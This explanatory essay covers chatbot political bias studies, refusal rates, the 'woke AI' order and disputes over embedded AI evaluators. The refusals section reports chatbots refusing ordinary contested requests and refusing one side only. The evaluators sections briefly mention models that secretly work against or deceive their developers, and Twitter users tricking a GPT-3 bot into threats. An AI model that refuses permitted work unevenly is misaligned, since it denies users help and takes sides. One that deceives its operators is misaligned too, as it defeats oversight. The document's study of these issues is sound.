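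Anthropic's test used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending a Republican one. The grader, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt designed to encourage balance and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, so the scores are not fully comparable. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the widest disagreement between graders was over Llama 4, when GPT-5 did the grading. GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful without doing what the user had asked.

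Newer tests have produced less favorable results for the models. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for bias that a reader would miss in any single answer. They paired topics such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering narrower criticisms hedged with reminders about ordinary Muslims.

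Phan's team scored the models separately for balanced rhetoric and helpfulness. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for balance and 76% for helpfulness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%. When the team reran Anthropic's paired requests on current models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still scored about 90%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. Training on roughly 1,000 prompts raised one small open model from 21% to 62% for balance and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness, so companies can apparently reduce this kind of bias if they want to. Phan and most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a group best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, and they would be unlikely to do this work if they wanted AI to be partisan.

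Convovo, a research studio, asked two AI models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the American midterms of November 2026 and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI replied that Convovo had used the developer interface, which doesn't show what people see in ChatGPT.

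A Princeton team had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a small amount, a tenth of a standard deviation. The figures are preliminary and AI judges rated the answers, but the results support OpenAI's reply. They also suggest that a chatbot may give each side slightly more of what it already believes, a concern missing from Andreessen's argument.

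Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no party. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

### Refusals

The complaint about refusals was strong in early 2024. The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, gave six chatbots 140 requests on contested subjects, and the chatbots refused about 40% of them. All six refused to write a post opposing transgender women's participation in women's sport, while most would write one in favour. Refusing only one of these requests takes a side, even if a company sees both as risky.

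Later refusal rates are mostly lower. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Llama 4 refused most often, at 9% of requests. Anthropic's own models refused 3% and 5%, and Grok 4 refused almost none. The two tests used different requests, so the difference doesn't establish that refusals fell. Still, the results don't look like the ever-growing restriction Andreessen predicted.

Google's models are an exception. Barmettler cites earlier studies in which Gemini refused 79% of questions during the 2024 European elections, and its predecessor Bard refused 90% of queries about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English. In Barmettler's own experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the Swiss referendums when given the short German summary. Barmettler counted any reply without a clear yes or no as a refusal, so the count may include replies that discussed the referendum. Avoiding elections altogether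 may annoy users, but it doesn't favour a party.

Companies can't simply reduce refusals and increase balance at the same time. A model can look perfectly fair by hedging every answer. Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness on Claude models and found that the rhetoric became more balanced, but the answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

Some conservatives are concerned about a different kind of refusal, in which people are denied access to AI models altogether. Kendal (2026), in *Claude shows the future*, warns that AI companies can deny their tools to lawful groups with disfavoured views. Tests of a model's answers can't detect this, because the researcher running them already has an account.

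### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order cites image generators that changed the race of historical figures. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these terms into contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

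Critics object that the order is itself state pressure on speech. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) pointed out that the order's definition of bias relies on the government's positions on disputed matters, including diversity programmes. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues more broadly against official control of AI output, telling readers to picture a government run "not by your friends, but by your enemies." If courts don't treat that output as protected speech, Barthold writes in *AI and the First Amendment* (2026), the state could make a model avoid the subject of Gaza or treat diversity programmes as toxic.

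Supporters can reply that the order covers only what the government buys. Any customer may set requirements for what it buys, and a company that dislikes them can sell to everyone else. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. This is a good answer as long as companies keep a separate version for federal customers. If they find it cheaper to adjust one model for everybody, the order will also shape what the public reads.

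There is little evidence that this has happened. The Decoder inferred that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing for bias because of the administration's demands, but Anthropic says it had been reporting such assessments since February 2025, five months before the order, and training for balance since early 2024. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted. Companies may still have anticipated the pressure.

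### Tracing a slant to its source

A left-leaning answer looks the same whether it came from the training text, the raters, a moderation rule or an attempt to reward truth. To identify the source, a researcher would need copies of one model from before and after each stage, which companies rarely release. Santurkar and Rozado came closest by comparing base models with tuned ones. Their results point to fine-tuning, but that stage reflects both the raters' preferences and the company's written rules.

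Researchers worried about existential risk from advanced AI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped develop training on human ratings in 2017 as a way of getting systems to do what people want. The technique trains a model toward whatever preferences the ratings contain, and xAI can use it as easily as Google can. An investigator would learn more about who chose those preferences, and why, from a company's rating guidelines and the drafts of its rules than from another questionnaire.

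## How existential-risk researchers responded

### A warning in 2022

Some people who worried about extinction anticipated the confusion. In 2022, the year before Andreessen's essay, a contributor to an online effective altruism forum complained that AI companies were calling their content filters "AI safety". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fund or carry out work on existential risk.) The writer was referring to image generators that rejected an innocent prompt and then produced something offensive on the next one. The writer suspected that the companies mainly wanted to avoid liability, since somebody else would release an open copy of the same model within months.

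The post made three arguments. First, censors have a poor record. Almost everyone now thinks Hollywood's Hays Code was a mistake, and at least one Chinese image generator rejected prompts containing the word "democracy". Second, a filter that hides a model's bad output doesn't change the model, so people feel safer than they are, and developers may overlook serious faults because nobody sees the unusual cases. Third, people who saw these filters presented as safety would dismiss the whole field, including the researchers trying to prevent extinction. The writer thought the field was partly to blame, because many people saw OpenAI as its leading member, and OpenAI's best-known safety measures were releasing GPT-2 in stages and stopping users from making realistic faces with its image generator, DALL-E.

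The writer advised companies to block as little as possible in public, and to say openly when a rule existed to avoid lawsuits. The writer also advised researchers to use separate names for reducing bias and preventing extinction, and to explain their work to journalists. If a company had to exclude material, the writer preferred leaving it out of the training data to refusing requests for it, because users would find that less oppressive. This is odd advice for calming a fear of censorship, because it replaces refusals, which users can see and complain about, with removals they can't see.

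One commenter objected that the post never explained what was wrong with stopping a model from producing slurs or threats. People on Twitter had tricked a bot built on GPT-3 into threatening violence, which seemed a good reason for some filtering. The commenter also doubted that the public confused AI safety with AI ethics, since the writer's evidence was a few tweets found by searching for both terms. The writer answered the first objection with the example of TikTok, where users got around filters by swapping banned words for similar-sounding ones, and videos about sex education and war became harder to find. The commenter thought that wrongly blocking a chatbot's sentence did much less harm than wrongly blocking a person's, and the writer agreed that it probably did.

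Another commenter warned that tens of millions of centrists, conservatives and libertarians, who already distrusted the big technology companies' moderation, might come to think that AI safety meant automating it. The writer replied that the left had grievances too, for example when filters blocked queer topics.

### Looking for another name

Eliezer Yudkowsky campaigned for people worried about extinction to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead of the contested terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment". Andreessen had noticed the name by June 2023, but few people used it. Members of the same online communities thought it sounded too ridiculous to spread, and one pointed out that other groups could take over any successful replacement as they had taken over "AI safety". Many critics called the movement "doomers", which its members find rude.

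In March 2024, shortly after Google's image generator had embarrassed the company, Yudkowsky told Albergotti that different problems, such as "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks use AI to make fair loans, need different names. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, also advised people to name the particular thing that worried them, such as deepfakes. Someone who had attended that week's meeting of the committee advising the White House said that "AI safety" could come to mean "woke AI" to conservatives if it covered both content moderation, which is inherently political, and preventing bioweapons, which isn't.

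Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a prominent critic of content moderation, told Albergotti that existential risk was obviously different from the number of Muslim women in headscarves that an image generator draws. He blamed the confusion between the two on people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion), who he thought benefited from it.

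Yudkowsky said that most people who work on AI bias have been very scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that they were broadening every term for anti-extinction work in order to kill it. Albergotti reports no evidence for this motive. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do want catastrophe to lose its automatic priority, which is part of what Yudkowsky feared, but they argue for this openly.

His guess also leaves out his own side's role, since by Krueger's account existential-risk researchers had first broadened "safety" themselves. In a later online discussion within their community, one participant went further and accused existential-risk groups of deliberately blurring the difference because it won them political capital with the left. This person also claimed that safety staff at OpenAI had treated protecting its brand and preventing extinction as one job because this gave them more influence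 there. The participant offered to find links but didn't supply them, so the claim about OpenAI is only an allegation. Another participant gave a more innocent reason, which was that researchers can't test a future catastrophe directly, so they run a small experiment on a present-day model and describe it as a step towards preventing one.

Participants in the same discussion also addressed a factual question behind the speech-control charge, whether the people who work on AI safety also decide what chatbots may say. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude would refuse to write a sexy story or explain how to make a plague, and would give the same justification for both. Another replied that other people at AI companies write the detailed content rules. Safety teams, this participant said, had helped invent training on human ratings, which companies then used to enforce those rules, but most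 of the teams' other work, such as studying a model's internal workings, had no such use. If that is right, existential-risk researchers supplied an important tool for controlling what chatbots say, but did not write the rules it enforces.

### Replies to Andreessen and to the Trump administration

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers, wrote a direct reply to Andreessen in 2023. Patel shared his doubts about regulation and the fear of misinformation, and agreed with much of his argument about speech. But Patel objected that Andreessen had left the problem of misalignment unanswered. Software can be misaligned without being alive, as with the imaginary cleaning robot that switches off its own vision, so Andreessen's reason for dismissing the problem, that software isn't alive, doesn't resolve it. The problem would still need an answer even if everything Andreessen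 wrote about hate speech were right.

Krueger, replying to the political version of the claim, wrote that the Trump administration and technology interests had conflated AI safety with "wokeness" and used this to attack widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He admitted that the early work on racial and gender bias had made this easier, but added that later studies had found models biased against conservatives, so bias ought to concern both parties. He wasn't sure how well the attack had worked. It had led to some rebranding as "AI security", but he thought that confusion over the word "safety" hadn't damaged the debate too much.

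Krueger also joked that future historians would struggle to follow all this. He said ethicists and accelerationists each mistake safety people for the other camp and dislike them for it, while safety people hope to get on with both.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. His first step, quoted in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), was for each leading company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as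 an example.

Outside assessors had previously worked with much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that assessors often had limited access to models, limited information and little time, which made their findings less reliable. As recently as October 2026, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report on terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

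On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of twelve research groups. The signatories wanted evaluators to examine the AI systems themselves, serious incidents of real-world harm, and the ways companies train, deploy, oversee and safeguard their models. They set five conditions:

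- Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep full editorial control.
- Each company should admit several groups with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and speak directly to the company's board. The company may make limited redactions, for instance to protect security or customers' privacy.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such a dispute.
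- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive customer data.

None of the conditions would let an evaluator block a release or change what a model says. Evaluators would get their power from seeing a great deal and being free to talk about it.

Companies have adopted the idea unevenly. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that these fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

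### "Trust & Safety 2.0"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, attacked the open letter the day it appeared. His X post, which a user copied to the conservative forum Free Republic as *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026), is the most specific version of the speech-control charge. Sacks wrote that during earlier "media-generated panics" over Russia and Covid, social media companies had created trust and safety teams to censor conservatives and dissidents, with help from left-wing nonprofits. He said the plan now was to put "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. He said their censorship would be "far more comprehensive, but also more subtle", and that whenever they didn't get their way, they would tell the press that the company was risking humanity.

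Sacks had been arguing against the wider campaign for days, mostly without mentioning speech. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His case against an approval regime doesn't depend on whether evaluators are censors. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he instead wanted to discipline AI developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause.

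Sacks's history of trust and safety is disputed. In July 2026 Mike Masnick, who writes about trust and safety at Techdirt, wrote that nearly all such work has nothing to do with removing content. He also argued that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor protected expression, and that private platforms are choosing what to associate with. That argument may not satisfy a conservative whose account a platform suspended, but it matters for Sacks's claim that trust and safety teams got around the First Amendment, which limits the government and not private companies.

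Three days after Sacks's post, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, published a longer version of the charge. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) names people and organisations, so readers can check what kind of evidence there is for the charge.

The career of Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and democracy, offers the best evidence of a move from speech rules to AI. In 2021, when Facebook's Oversight Board was considering Donald Trump's suspension, Ovadya sent it a list of alternatives to restoring or banning the account. For example, Facebook could delay Trump's posts by seven days or limit how often he posted. It could also make people watch instructional material and answer questions before they saw content that broke its rules. In 2023 OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee advising on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments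 in letting the public help set rules for AI. The suggested questions included how chatbots should handle public figures and disputed viewpoints.

Andreessen predicted that people who had worked on speech rules for social media would do the same for AI, and Ovadya did. But this connection concerns what chatbots say. OpenAI's grants were for consulting the public about a chatbot's rules, three years before anyone proposed embedding evaluators at the company. Ovadya's career is therefore better evidence about who advises on chatbot rules than about METR.

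The foundation's summary describes METR's chief executive as an advocate of open borders, and objects that METR collaborates with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Views on immigration have little bearing on whether an evaluator can tell that a model is deceiving its operators, though they would matter if METR graded chatbots' answers about immigration. The same test would also disqualify a conservative evaluator with strong views on the border. RAND's federal funding is weak evidence of a left-wing scheme, since Trump has been running the federal government since January 2025.

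### Ties to effective altruism and to the companies

Critics whose concern is not speech have also documented the connection that Sacks's phrase "EA minders" refers to. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the movement of money and staff among AI companies, effective altruist charities and the forum's members. Many of those groups grew on effective altruist funding. The head of one member, Guidelight, had previously worked for OpenAI, an effective altruist funder and two research institutes that received effective altruist money. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a similar chain linked BP and Shell to a group called "Cleaner Futures".

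Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, found similar doubts among some White House officials, who thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. A lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

These ties are good grounds for doubting an evaluator's independence, but they point to a different danger from the one Sacks describes. Bak-Coleman worries that evaluators will go easy on companies whose staff and investors they know. Gyges thinks METR can't restrain Anthropic, because METR is too small and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The evaluator Gyges describes is the opposite of an "unfireable" minder. Sacks's word does fit what the signatories want, since protection from retaliation would make an evaluator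 harder to remove.

A shared background in effective altruism might make evaluators too quick to find signs of catastrophe, but it's harder to see why it would make them suppress conservative opinions. The signatories weren't all effective altruists, either. Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both warn of extinction, signed alongside Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for research on racial bias in AI. Their signing together gives Sacks some support on another point, because the two groups that Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart were now asking for the same access.

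The censorship charge depends most on whether evaluators would control what models say, and critics have the least evidence for this. Sacks was describing a plan, so his examples come from social media. The route he suggests is indirect but possible, since a company that fears a bad report might make its model more cautious. Evaluators who find that a model helps with hacking or dangerous biology could cause it to refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. This would become political censorship only if an evaluator treated lawful political answers as a safety failure.

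Most of the work that evaluators have described has little to do with controlling speech. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers the risk of losing control of models that secretly work against their developers. Apollo wants evaluators to test companies' safety claims and publish the results. But the forum's letter is broader. It covers real-world harm and safeguards in general, and one early use of the forum's standard was a mental health evaluation. Evaluators who assess how a chatbot treats a distressed user have to judge what it says. Although this isn't a partisan question, it is about content, and critics can reasonably ask where such assessments would stop.

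### Byrne's legal argument

The lawyer Preston Byrne, who represents clients in disputes with foreign internet regulators, had made a different argument five days before Sacks. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?* (2026), Byrne argues that developing software in America is generally protected expression unless the developer intends to commit or help with a crime. He concludes that a law limiting how companies develop AI restricts speech, regardless of what the models output or who evaluates them. On this view, even a perfectly neutral evaluator would be a problem if the government forced a company to admit one.

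Byrne rejects Amodei's comparison with banking for the same reason. He argues that supervisors can sit in banks because the constitution protects speech but not accounting fraud. He prefers a comparison with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising-industry body that disbanded in 2024. According to the House Judiciary Committee, it worked with foreign regulators to push Twitter towards stricter moderation and helped organise boycotts when platforms refused. However, the alliance could threaten a platform's advertising income, which gave it more leverage over companies than an evaluator who only publishes reports.

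The First Amendment argument doesn't apply to what Anthropic did in October, because a company may invite in anyone it likes. Byrne replies that the voluntary stage won't last. Amodei's essay says the most effective method would be regulation that also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", and such a law would raise Byrne's question.

Courts might answer the question differently. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could defend compulsory testing for dangerous capabilities on similar grounds, but it would have a much harder time defending a rule about a chatbot's opinions.

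Even if courts accepted Byrne's argument, it wouldn't show that AI safety is a cover for moderation, because it would apply equally to a law requiring companies to test whether their models can help build a bioweapon. Other opponents of the safety movement argue against it without making any claim about censorship of opinions. Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly and deprive the public of the tools to defend itself.

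### No answer on speech

The evaluator METR responded to complaints about evaluators' independence by telling Curi that it takes no money from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation had finished. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating models.

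Neither METR nor the AI Evaluator Forum appears to have answered the charge about speech. They may think it too far from their work to deserve a reply, but without one, Sacks's description goes unchallenged for readers who know evaluators only from his post. The British government dealt with the same suspicion in 2025 by stating that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The forum's standard could similarly rule out judging a model's lawful political answers, though the wording would have to leave room for work such as the mental health evaluation.
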